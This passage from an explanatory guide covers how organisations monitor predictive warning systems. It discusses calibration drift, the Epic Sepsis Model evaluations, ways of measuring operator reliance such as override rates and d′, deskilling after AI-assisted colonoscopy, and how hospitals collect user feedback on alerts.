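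Some systems display a number that looks like a probability but isn't one. The Epic Sepsis Model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, which *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* describes as "not an absolute probability". Wong and colleagues found that the threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare. A nurse who moved between the two would have to relearn what a given score means.

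With enough outcomes, an analyst can convert such scores into probabilities. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, did this for a neural network that sorted 10,000 test images into vehicles and animals. They fitted a curve that shifts and stretches the scores on the log-odds scale, much as the intercept and slope do. The network was so overconfident that a score of 99% for "vehicle" corresponds to a probability of about 66% on their curve. An analyst should fit such a curve to one set of cases and test it on later ones, since it will suit the cases used to draw it.

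### Detecting drift

A model's calibration can get worse while its ranking of patients stays the same. Guan and colleagues describe a study of seven models that predict acute kidney injury. Over nine years, the models continued to rank patients about as well as before, but their predicted risks moved away from the actual rates. Kidney injury had changed in frequency and in how it related to the variables the models used. A hospital that tracked only the area under the curve would have missed the problem, because that measure reflects only ranking.

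The simplest way to watch for drift is to plot each month's positive predictive value on a control chart with upper and lower limits. In the invented example, with 500 warnings a month and a true value of 30%, the monthly figure would vary by chance but stay within about four points of 30% in 95% of months. A sudden fall to 20% would be obvious immediately, but a slow decline could stay within the limits for several months.

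A *cumulative-sum chart*, or CUSUM, finds small, lasting changes sooner because it adds up the deviations. Franck and colleagues trace it to a 1954 paper by Page, a statistician. After each outcome, the analyst updates a running total *U*:

new *U* = the larger of 0 and (old *U* + *X* − *m* − *K*)

*X* is 1 for a false alarm and 0 for a correct warning, *m* is the usual share of false alarms, and *K* is half the smallest increase in that share worth detecting quickly. The chart signals when *U* reaches a limit *H*.

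In the example, *m* is 0.70. To detect a rise to 0.80, the analyst sets *K* at 0.05. Each false alarm then adds 0.25 to the total and each correct warning subtracts 0.75. While 70% of warnings are false, the subtractions outweigh the additions and the total keeps returning to zero. If the base rate halves, as in the earlier table, about 83% of warnings are false and the total climbs.

The limit determines how soon the chart signals. With *H* at 10, it would detect this change after about 120 warnings on average, or eight to nine days, compared with about 55 warnings with *H* at 5. But when nothing had changed, the lower limit would produce a false signal about every 440 warnings, which is more than once a month. The higher limit would produce one about every 7,400 warnings, or every 15 months. Establishing outcomes adds to either delay. If a warning counts as false only after 30 days, the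 chart will be about a month behind.

This version treats all warnings alike, although a false warning labelled 80% is stronger evidence of a problem than one labelled 20%. Franck and colleagues' chart accounts for this difference by comparing, for each case, the outcome's likelihood under the stated probability with its likelihood under a particular kind of miscalibration. The chart needs only the predictions and outcomes, so a hospital or factory can use it on a supplier's system without access to the underlying model.

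People can stop paying attention to a monitor that raises too many false alarms. *KAISEN* (2026), which audits clinical risk models for differences between groups of patients, tested the trade-off between detecting shifts and avoiding false alarms in 48 runs, each with an artificial shift halfway through. With the lowest alarm limit, the monitoring chart detected 41 of the shifts but raised 59 false alarms. Doubling the limit reduced false alarms to 11 and detections to 38, and increased the typical delay from zero to two monitoring periods. The higher limit is probably better for most organisations, unless a delay of two periods could cause serious harm.

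A signal also doesn't show what caused it. The model may have got worse, the fault may have become rarer, a sensor may have changed, reviewers may have adopted a stricter definition, or operators may have started preventing more of the predicted breakdowns.

### Windows, small samples and subgroups

A *window* is the set of recent cases used to calculate a figure. With a short window, the organisation notices changes sooner but sees more random variation. In the invented example, the predictive value for one week, with about 125 warnings, could easily be eight points too high or too low. Over a year the margin of error is about one point, but if the predictive value fell to 20% in December, the annual figure would still be 29%.

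*A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026) describes a test that an analyst can update with each new patient by keeping a few totals for each risk group. In simulations, the test detected a calibration slope of 0.8 in 99% of runs after 2,000 patients. Because the totals cover the whole period since the model came into use, the paper recommends restarting them each month or quarter to follow drift.

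Calibration can also be checked over a window that moves forward in steps. During the COVID-19 pandemic in New York, *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* checked the calibration of its models on the latest 2,000 patients, moving the window forward by 500 patients at a time. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* proposes tracking the expected calibration error over a rolling window and acting only if the error stays above a limit. Waiting in this way should avoid some false signals but delay the response.

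The amount of past data that works best for detecting a problem may not be the best amount for correcting it. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that the amount of past data made little difference to simple recalibration. Strategies that re-estimated the whole model generally improved with more past data, but never did better than simple recalibration.

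Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without for a calibration curve. With fewer cases, they consider it reasonable to estimate only the intercept and slope. The invented example has 150 correct warnings a month, so a curve for the warnings would need about six weeks of data.

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues explain that a statistical test can miss serious miscalibration when the sample is small, and can find a trivial error statistically significant when the sample is very large. The test result also doesn't show whether the probabilities are too high or too low, or by how much, so the analyst still has to look at the reliability table. Repeated testing adds false signals. If an organisation tests a perfectly calibrated system every month and accepts a 5% chance of a false signal each time, it has a 46% chance of at least one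 false signal in a year. If it tests the system separately at ten sites, it should expect about six a year.

The organisation still needs to look at sites, equipment and groups of patients separately, because errors can cancel out in the combined figures. Suppose that half of the 150 warnings labelled 50% in the invented example concern pumps and the other half fans. If 45 of the pump warnings and 15 of the fan warnings were right, the correct figures would be 60% for pumps and 20% for fans, and the table's 40% would be wrong for both. According to *Emerging algorithmic bias*, which followed models of surgical risk over ten years, current practice is to monitor and update a model for the patient population as a whole.

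Results for the updated Epic model at three hospitals near Boston, in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation*, differed greatly by age:

| Age group | Stays with sepsis | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 0.7% | 35% | 0.8% | 23% |
| 34 to 69 | 2.7% | 59% | 8.9% | 16% |
| Over 69 | 7.0% | 67% | 32% | 14% |

Sepsis was ten times as common in the oldest group as in the youngest, but an alert was less likely to be right for the oldest patients, because the model flagged almost a third of those who did not have sepsis. In the youngest group, the model missed nearly two thirds of cases, although the figures for that group are less certain because only 54 of its patients had sepsis. Still, a nurse on a ward for young adults could hardly tell from the overall predictive value of 14.5% that missed cases were a greater risk there than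 false alerts.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Studies of the Epic Sepsis Model show how much measured accuracy depends on how researchers define sepsis and which predictions they include. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the first version on 38,455 hospitalisations from 2018 and 2019. The area under the curve was only 0.63. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 hospitalisations, and the model missed 1,709 of these (67%). It gave alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations (18%), of which 843 involved sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%.

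Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap mainly to differing definitions of sepsis and its onset. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The researchers used clinical criteria closer to those of US health agencies and did not credit the model with alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition that was less meaningful to hospitals and patients.

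Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the findings. The company said that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. It also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed.

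The objection about the threshold is fair in that a higher one would have produced fewer alerts, though the study used one within Epic's recommended range. But a higher threshold would also have missed more than 67% of the sepsis cases, and it would not have changed the area under the curve, which covers every possible threshold. The 183 patients are a real potential benefit, at a rate of about one for every 38 hospitalisations with an alert. The argument about local tuning was more promising, but testing it would require new data.

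A later Michigan study examined the model's predictions for 77,000 adults in hospital. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model appeared accurate when researchers included predictions made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis. Clinicians already suspected sepsis by then, so anyone measuring the accuracy of early warnings should first exclude those predictions.

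Researchers at Northwell Health, a hospital group in New York, later combined 22 outside evaluations of Epic's tools, covering 2.3 million patients at 34 sites, in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026). TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports an average area under the curve of 0.65 for the sepsis model, 0.70 for a model of unplanned readmission and 0.79 for one of patient deterioration. The averages were consistently lower than Epic's own figures, so the poor result in Michigan was not limited to one hospital.

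Epic replied that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models, and pointed to a study by Wong and colleagues of the new sepsis model. That study supports Epic's reply. The four health systems in the study had each adapted the new model to their own past patients, and the old model ran in the background for comparison. The old model's area under the curve was 0.65 to 0.84, and the new model did better at every site. The new model also remained useful, with an area of 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis.

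The older results still matter because more than 100 organisations were using the first version in August 2025. The new version cannot give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, and at Michigan this excluded 30% of sepsis cases from the analysis. Wong and colleagues also identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and cultures, so they could not count patients whose sepsis nobody treated.

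The method of counting affects the new model's area under the curve as well as its predictive value. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation* found an area of 0.86 when it used each patient's highest relevant score, but 0.62 when it assessed predictions throughout the stay. When the researchers simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, as hospitals do to reduce interruptions, the area fell to 0.53, hardly better than chance. They suggest that early false alerts silenced useful later ones. They had not adapted the model to their hospitals, so a tuned version might do better.

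A sepsis model can remain accurate when it is used in a different health system. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested a model from Duke University on 205,005 visits to another health system's emergency departments. The area under the curve was 0.91 to 0.96 across four sites. However, the positive predictive value averaged over all levels of sensitivity was only about 18% to 25%, so most alerts could be false at many thresholds.

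A warning can also be less accurate than its supplier reported and still help. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) compared care in two children's emergency departments before and after they introduced an alert that prompted staff to meet about a possible case. The model performed worse than the supplier had reported. But children with sepsis received their first rapid dose of fluids about 17 minutes sooner, and their first antibiotic after 102 minutes instead of 112, although the difference for antibiotics was of borderline statistical significance. The share of children with sepsis who died within 30 days fell from 6.1% (45 of 741) to 4.7% (52 of 1,114), which could be due to chance. The study had no comparison group over the same period, so other changes in care may explain some or all of the improvement.

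## Measuring whether operators rely on the right warnings

Many organisations judge reliance by the *override rate*, the share of warnings that operators decide not to act on. This rate is easy to calculate from a log, but two groups of operators can have the same rate and still handle warnings very differently.

Suppose sites A and B each receive 500 warnings a month, of which 150 are right and 350 are false. Operators at each site act on 260 and override the other 240, an override rate of 48%.

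| Invented example | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Right warnings acted on | 120 of 150 (80%) | 78 of 150 (52%) |
| False warnings acted on | 140 of 350 (40%) | 182 of 350 (52%) |
| Override rate | 48% | 48% |
| Share of warnings acted on that were right | 46% | 30% |
| d′ | about 1.1 | 0 |

Operators at site A act on right warnings twice as often as on false ones, while operators at site B act on 52% of both. Site B has more under-reliance (72 right warnings overridden, compared with 30 at site A) and more over-reliance (182 false warnings followed, compared with 140). A manager who saw only the override rate might tell both sites to override less, which could lead operators at site A to follow more false warnings.

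### Telling right warnings from false ones

The last row of the table comes from signal detection theory, which separates people's ability to tell two things apart from their general willingness to act. The measure of ability is *d′* ("d prime"):

d′ = *z*(share of right warnings acted on) − *z*(share of false warnings acted on)

The function *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. It is 0 for 50%, 0.84 for 80% and −0.25 for 40%. For site A, d′ is 0.84 + 0.25, or about 1.1. For site B, the two shares are equal, so d′ is 0. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) describes a d′ of 0 as chance performance and a d′ of 5 as nearly perfect.

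A month of data is enough to distinguish these two sites, but not individual operators. The 95% interval for d′ is roughly 0.8 to 1.4 at site A and −0.2 to 0.2 at site B. An operator at site A who received 25 of the 500 warnings would have an interval of about −0.1 to 2.3, so a ranking of operators would mostly reflect chance. The formula also fails when the share of right or false warnings acted on is 0% or 100%, which is common in small samples. Analysts usually avoid this by adding 0.5 to both the number acted on and the number overridden, for right and false warnings separately.

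A low d′ may not be the operators' fault. The screen at site B may not show the sensor readings that operators at site A use to spot a false warning, or the false warnings at site B may look exactly like the right ones.

A high d′ doesn't prove that operators act often enough, either. Suppose ignoring a fault is *k* times as bad as making an unnecessary check. The mistakes at site A are then as bad as 140 + 30*k* unnecessary checks, while acting on every warning would lead to 350. If *k* is more than 7, operators at site A would do better to check every warning, provided they had time for 500 checks. An organisation therefore has to estimate how bad each kind of mistake is before it can call an override rate too high or too low.

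The log also needs a definition of acting on a warning. Schuler distinguishes operators who follow an alarm at once from those who check it against other information first. In Schuler's analysis of earlier laboratory experiments, people checked more often when the automation was less accurate. The log needs a separate category for checks, because counting them as overrides would make careful operators appear to neglect warnings, while counting them as compliance would make them appear to follow warnings blindly.

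### Reviewing whether overrides were justified

Hospitals have real cases that resemble sites A and B. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of the alerts that doctors see when they prescribe drugs. Override rates ranged from 46% to 96%, and the share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. In one outpatient study, doctors overrode 77% of drug allergy alerts and 78% of kidney function alerts. Reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney overrides.

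In most of these studies, doctors, pharmacists or nurses compared the reason for each override with the patient's record and published guidelines. One of the most common reasons was "will monitor". A reviewer who accepts that reason should also check that the monitoring took place.

The share of justified overrides can also mislead. At site B, 168 of the 240 overrides (70%) concern false warnings, but operators who overrode at random would do just as well, because 70% of all warnings are false. At site A, the share of justified overrides is 88%. Reviewers also need to examine some of the warnings that operators acted on, because they cannot find over-reliance by reviewing overrides alone.

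In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) reviewed whether doctors in a Seoul emergency department were right to follow or override 382 drug alerts. Only 28 of the alerts were relevant to the patient. Doctors followed 13 of these and overrode 15. Of the 354 irrelevant alerts, they overrode 340 with good reason and wrongly followed 8. The reviewers could not judge the responses to the other 6.

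Doctors followed 46% of relevant alerts and only 2% to 4% of irrelevant ones, so they were not ignoring everything, even though their overall override rate of 93% looks like severe alarm fatigue. They still overrode more than half of the relevant alerts, which is a real danger to patients.

This would not have been visible from the log alone. An earlier study of the same hospital's alerts used only log data and reported an override rate of 62%. Park and colleagues found that doctors often removed an order after an alert and then re-entered it. The log counted the removal as acceptance, while the reviewers counted a repeat within 48 hours as an override. According to the log, doctors had accepted 14 of the 28 relevant alerts (50%) and 168 of the 354 irrelevant ones (47%), which would make them look like the operators at site B.

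The rise from 62% to 93% has other possible causes, since the researchers chose 20 alerts that doctors frequently overrode, and the hospital had changed the supplier of its alert rules. The reviewers also disagreed a good deal. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.47 on whether an alert was relevant and 0.28 on whether the doctor responded well. Agreement between reviewers was 0.79 to 0.97 in the studies that Poly and colleagues collected.

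A justified override can still be wrong. If a pump runs quietly and its other readings are normal, an operator may reasonably override a warning about a bearing that fails the next day. Reviewers should therefore judge the decision before they learn the outcome, based on what the operator could have known. If many reasonable overrides prove wrong, the organisation probably needs to show operators better evidence, since telling them to be more careful would not help.

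### Comparing first and final judgements

Neither an override review nor d′ can show whether the advice changed anyone's mind. For that, the organisation needs a sample of cases in which operators recorded their own judgement before they saw the system's. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, explain two measures for such cases, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023:

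- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of wrong first judgements that people correct when the advice is right.
- *Relative self-reliance* is the share of right first judgements that people keep when the advice is wrong.

Both leave out cases in which the person's first judgement matches the advice, because nobody can tell whether they relied on the advice or on their own view.

In an invented sample, operators and the system disagree in 60 cases. In 40 of them, the system is right and the operator is wrong at first. The operator changes to the right answer in 28 of those 40, so relative AI reliance is 28/40, or 70%. In the other 20 cases, the operator is right at first and the system is wrong. The operator keeps the right answer in 9 of those 20, so relative self-reliance is 9/20, or 45%.

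How often operators gave in to right advice and how often they resisted wrong advice should be read together. Someone who always gave in to the system would score 100% and 0%, someone who never did would score 0% and 100%, and someone who changed their mind at random would have scores that add up to about 100%. The operators gave in to right advice 70% of the time and to wrong advice 55% of the time, so their scores were 70% and 45%, which add up to 115%. With only 60 cases, the 15-point difference could easily be due to chance.

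The operators were right in 37 of the 60 cases after seeing the advice, up from 20 before. If they had followed the system every time, they would have been right in 40. Training them to resist the system more often could make their decisions worse unless the training also helped them recognise the system's mistakes.

### Competing definitions and weak evidence

Researchers have not agreed on which mistakes to count. Raees and Papangelis found three definitions of appropriate reliance in the 22 experiments they reviewed. Ten used the "traditional" view, which compares only the advice with the final decision. Another ten used the relative measures. The remaining two used a "dominance" view, which classifies every combination of first judgement, advice and final decision by whether the result was good or bad.

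The choice of measure affects the results. Suppose an operator thinks a failing pump is sound, the system also classifies it as sound, and the operator leaves it running. The traditional view counts this as over-reliance, but the relative measures exclude it because the operator would have made the same mistake alone.

Researchers also divide by different totals when they calculate over-reliance. In the invented sample, operators gave up a right judgement for wrong advice 11 times, which is 55% of the 20 cases in which they could have made this mistake but only 18% of all 60 disagreements. A reader who compared the two percentages would think they came from very different operators. Raees and Papangelis list a formula that uses the larger total.

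Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, describe three tests for excessive reliance, which give conflicting verdicts in the invented examples:

| Reliance is excessive if people accept... | Result |
|---|---|
| a larger share of the output than is right | Excessive at both sites (52% accepted, 30% right) |
| wrong output more often than right output | Not excessive at site A (40% against 80%) or site B (52% of each) |
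| wrong advice when they were right at first, more often than right advice when they were wrong at first | Not excessive in the 60 cases (55% against 70%) |

The first test is the least useful for warnings. An operator may sensibly check a warning that has a 30% chance of being right, because a check costs much less than a breakdown. Whichever definition an organisation chooses, it should report the underlying counts so that others can calculate results under the other definitions.

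The experiments give little guidance on what scores to expect at work. In 20 of the 22, the participants were novices, mostly people recruited online. They judged hotel reviews, classified birds or planned trips, and in seven experiments the AI was simulated. Nurses and pilots, by contrast, have training, and their mistakes can kill people. Raees and Papangelis also note that most experiments measured one-off interactions, so they show little about how reliance changes over months of use.

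The first judgement may also not stay independent. Von Felten and colleagues asked 46 people to identify diseases from symptoms with the help of an AI, which in one condition had been trained on data with too many cases of dengue fever. The researchers noticed that repeated use of the AI could influence people's judgements even before they saw its advice for the next patient. Operators who come to share a system's tendencies will disagree with it less often, and the relative measures will not count the mistakes they have in common. Finding those mistakes still requires checking outcomes.

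### Why trust questionnaires cannot replace behaviour

Twenty of the 22 experiments also asked participants for opinions, such as how much they trusted the AI or how confident they felt. Questionnaires are quick, but a trust score usually describes the whole system, while good reliance depends on judging each warning individually. Operators at sites A and B could give identical scores. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may also report high trust in a system that tends to agree with them, whether or not they can recognise its errors.

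Questions about intentions have the same weakness. Figliè and colleagues had 134 industrial decision-makers use either a dashboard or an AI chatbot, then asked how willing they were to rely on it for later decisions. The researchers call this "intended reliance" and treat it as a precursor to behaviour, not a measure of it.

Questionnaires are more useful for explaining a result. If operators at site B write that they cannot see the vibration readings behind a warning, that is probably why their d′ is 0.

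### Response times

Most logs already record the time of each warning and response. A very fast response can show that nobody considered the warning. If a doctor dismisses a long drug alert in half a second, or a programmer approves an AI agent's permission request that quickly, they have not read it. Slow responses are harder to interpret, because the operator may have been checking the warning carefully or dealing with something else.

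In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) studied how long alerts lasted in US air traffic control, how often controllers responded and when. From this they estimated that 62% of the alerts about possible conflicts between aircraft in the en route phase of flight were nuisance alerts.

This is a reasonable way to find alerts that controllers don't need. It cannot show whether controllers neglect alerts they do need, because it treats a lack of response as evidence that the alert was a nuisance. To measure neglect, researchers have to establish separately whether each alert was right.

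### Inserted test cases

Real faults may be too rare to show how well operators detect them. Airports solve this problem with *threat image projection*, in which software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener should stop the bag, and a message then reveals that the threat was a test. The airport knows which images contained a false threat, so it can calculate the share that each screener caught.

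The same method can measure how much operators rely on the absence of a warning, which leaves almost no trace in ordinary records. Suppose a hospital takes 80 old scans, each with a tumour that its software missed, and mixes them into radiologists' current work. The radiologists read 40 of the scans with the software on, which marks nothing, and the other 40 with it off. If they find 24 tumours with the software on and 32 with it off, the absence of a warning may have made them less careful. The hospital needs the second group to tell whether the radiologists would have missed as many tumours without the software. Chance alone would still produce a gap this large about one time in twenty.

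An organisation can test for over-reliance by attaching a false warning to a case it knows to be sound. Staff have to withdraw each warning before anyone acts on it by treating a patient or dismantling a machine. In intensive care, even a brief false alarm can take a nurse away from someone who is ill, so archived cases or a simulator are better in such places.

Operators should know that tests happen, but not when. Knowing about the tests may make them more alert than usual, and test cases sometimes look artificial. Tests also make threats appear more often, and people generally find common targets more reliably than rare ones. The results are therefore likely to overstate how many real threats operators would catch. Test cases also have to stay out of the system's accuracy figures.

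### Whether false alarms always breed neglect

In some laboratory experiments, frequent false alarms lead to alarm fatigue, also known as the "cry wolf" effect, and Wiczorek and Meyer cite several studies that support this. The effect depends heavily on what else operators can see and do, although many people assume that frequent false alarms always cause it.

Schuler's analysis found that people more often followed alarms without checking them as the share of correct alarms (the positive predictive value) rose. Schuler also describes four experiments by Manzey and colleagues (2014), in which participants ran a simulated chemical plant and between 10% and 90% of alarms were correct. Many participants ignored alarms that were usually false when they had no way to check them, but they ignored far fewer when they could check, even if checking took more effort. They began to ignore alarms again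 when the researchers gave them more work on other tasks.

Neglecting warnings may also have benefits. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) found that student pilots in a flight simulation complied less with traffic alerts as false alerts became more common, but did better at a tracking task that stood in for flying the plane. Results for drivers are mixed. According to *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026), some simulator studies found that false alarms reduced compliance, while others found similar compliance at different false-alarm rates. In that paper's second experiment, participants ignored the warning sounds whether or not the sounds were fairly reliable.

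The best evidence from real work comes from air traffic control. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar tracks around 497 alerts at five US facilities. These alerts warn that two aircraft may be about to come too close together. The researchers used the tracks to decide whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed course, and how long this took.

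In one study of air traffic controllers, 47% of the alerts were false. Controllers at the facilities with the most false alerts did not miss more true alerts or respond to them later, which suggests that false alarms had not led them to neglect alerts. Aircraft did not come too close more often at those facilities either. Controllers had often acted before the alert appeared.

That last finding is probably the best explanation. Controllers watch the aircraft on radar, so they can check an alert immediately and may already know about the conflict, much like Manzey's participants who could check alarms. The study therefore provides little evidence about operators who depend on a warning to learn of a danger. Wickens and colleagues also studied only five facilities, so they could have missed a moderate effect. More than half of the alerts in their study were true, whereas only 7% of alerts in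 the Seoul emergency department were relevant.

False alarms don't always lead operators to ignore warnings. This is probably most likely when operators are busy, can't easily check a warning and find that most warnings are false.

An organisation can test for neglect by tracking responses to right warnings separately from responses to false ones. Suppose false alarms become more frequent at site A for a few months, and operators afterwards act on only 60% of right warnings and 20% of false ones. Their d′ is still 1.1, so they can tell right warnings from false ones as well as before, but they have become less willing to act. At 500 warnings a month, they now ignore 60 real faults instead of 30 and make 70 fewer unnecessary checks. The rise in the override rate from 48% to 68% would show that their behaviour had changed, but not whether they were ignoring more real faults.

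### Checking skill without the system

Operators who work with a system every day may get worse at working without it. This matters when the system fails, and also when it is wrong, because an operator needs some independent skill to notice the error.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports a study at four centres in Poland of whether doctors lose skill after working with AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas, which can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had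 performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before they began using AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The drop was 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

The study has no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something other than AI may have caused the fall in the detection rate. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on the waiting list. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have been more hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel. The rate fell most at the two centres where it had been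 highest, which can happen by chance when an unusually good period ends. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

On days with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was also below the 28.4% from before the launch, although that difference could be due to chance. Doctors may have lost more skill than the AI could make up for, or the patients or working conditions may have changed on all days. In either case, a hospital that compared only days with and without AI after the launch would have seen a gain of 3 points and missed that detection was lower on both than before the launch.

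In a Norwegian trial, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who had used AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before the doctors used AI, while they used it and after they lost access to it. The researchers measured the share of patients in whom the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

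| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. Their apparent gain afterwards almost disappeared when the researchers accounted for which doctor performed each colonoscopy. Three of the doctors with lower rates did few colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the group's overall figure.

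The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors used AI on some days and worked without it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone. They also counted only larger growths, so they could have missed a decline in finding small ones. For experienced doctors, the change in odds after AI could be anything from a 24% fall to a 12% rise, so a modest loss remains possible.

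*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, treats the Polish result as an early signal and found no other direct study of skill loss. Together with the Norwegian trial, the evidence justifies monitoring unaided skill but not assuming it will decline. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both colonoscopy studies, told Scientific American that there was no established remedy for this kind of skill loss.

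An organisation that wants to monitor unaided skill has to measure it before the system arrives, because it cannot recover that baseline later. After deployment, it can measure unaided skill again by turning the system off on random days if working without it is still acceptable practice, or by using archived cases and simulators if not. The samples have to be large. A hospital would need about 800 unaided colonoscopies in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28% to 22%.

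## Collecting and sorting reports from users

Logs and outcome checks can show that a warning is often wrong, but they seldom show why. In the invented example, the operator of pump 14 noticed a lorry that no sensor had recorded unloading next to the pump. That observation does little good until it reaches someone who can change the warning or repair the equipment.

### From the warning screen to the person who can fix it

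*Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) describes how two large US hospital groups, Mass General Brigham in Boston and Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, handle reports about their alerts. The alerts follow fixed rules, such as reminding a doctor about an overdue test. The study did not cover drug interaction warnings or predictive models.

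Users can comment in two ways, one of which is a feedback link on every alert. The link is shown as three faces, smiling, neutral and frowning, and clicking one opens a window for a comment. The link identifies the alert and the patient's visit, so the user doesn't have to describe them. The software immediately emails the comment, with the sender's name, to the team in charge of alerts.

Users can also type an override comment into the alert when they decline its recommendation. Every night a program emails the previous day's comments to the team, who read them each working day.

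The team investigates every comment sent through a link and every new problem in an override comment. Someone looks up the patient's record to see what was happening when the alert appeared, and tests the alert's rule. If the cause is still unclear, they contact the sender or ask a specialist. The team corrects the alert if necessary and tries to tell the sender what it found. Users are often grateful for the reply, and some mention other problems with the records software.

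The team can't act on a frowning face without a comment, because they can't tell whether the user disliked the alert or the records software in general.

Users also enter text in comment boxes that was meant to go elsewhere. Some typed their password into the override box, so the hospitals added a filter to keep likely passwords out of the emails. Others wrote "please discuss with patient" or noted that a patient's implant was safe for an MRI scan, apparently expecting the MRI staff to read it, but the MRI staff never received these notes. A comment box should therefore show who will read the comments and when.

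A link on the pump's yellow warning banner could work the same way, attaching the pump number, time, software version and score to the operator's note about the lorry. Whoever reads the note needs to be able to call a technician as well as a developer, because changing the software would not fix the loose bracket.

### How few alerts draw a comment

Rubins and colleagues counted alerts and comments from January 2019 to June 2022:

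| | Mass General Brigham | Vanderbilt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts shown | 21.3 million | 26.1 million | 47.5 million |
| Override comments | 393,444 | 229,826 | 623,270 |
| Comments through feedback links | 2,033 | 606 | 2,639 |

Users left an override comment on about one alert in 76 and commented through a link on about one in 18,000. The researchers suggest that the override box gets more use because it is part of the normal workflow, but comments through the links are more likely to concern something that needs changing.

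More than half of the 876 different alerts at Mass General Brigham never received a comment through a link, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence that an alert works.

### Two faults that users found

One of the hospital groups had an alert for patients due to have an anaesthetic while taking monoamine oxidase inhibitors, a type of antidepressant that can interact with anaesthetic drugs. Staff changed the rule to show the alert for every patient over 18 so that they could take a screenshot for an information document. The changed rule then went live by mistake.

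Negative comments began to arrive through the links within minutes of the clinics opening, and the team corrected the rule within four hours of the mistake. By then the alert had appeared in 2,042 patient encounters. It now appears in about 1.5 encounters a day. A report of the same fault to the IT help desk took much longer to reach the team.

The second, less obvious fault was in an alert that warned anaesthetists when a patient had not received a beta blocker, a drug that slows the heart, in the 24 hours before heart bypass surgery. One user overrode it with the comment that the patient had "already received beta blocker". The team found that the patient had received two doses of carvedilol, a beta blocker missing from the alert's list. After they added it, the alert appeared 97% less often.

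A log would have shown that users kept overriding this alert, but the team knew where to look because of the comment. Other alerts can have the same omission, so it makes sense to check them after fixing this one.

Some complaints point to a problem with the explanation. Rubins and colleagues describe a set of new sepsis alerts whose users kept writing that their patients did not have sepsis and that they couldn't see why the alerts had appeared. The team added the patient's risk factors, vital signs and test results to the alert text. The alerts appeared as often as before, but clinicians said informally that they were better. Many of the complaints may still have been right about the patients, but Rubins and colleagues did not measure how many.

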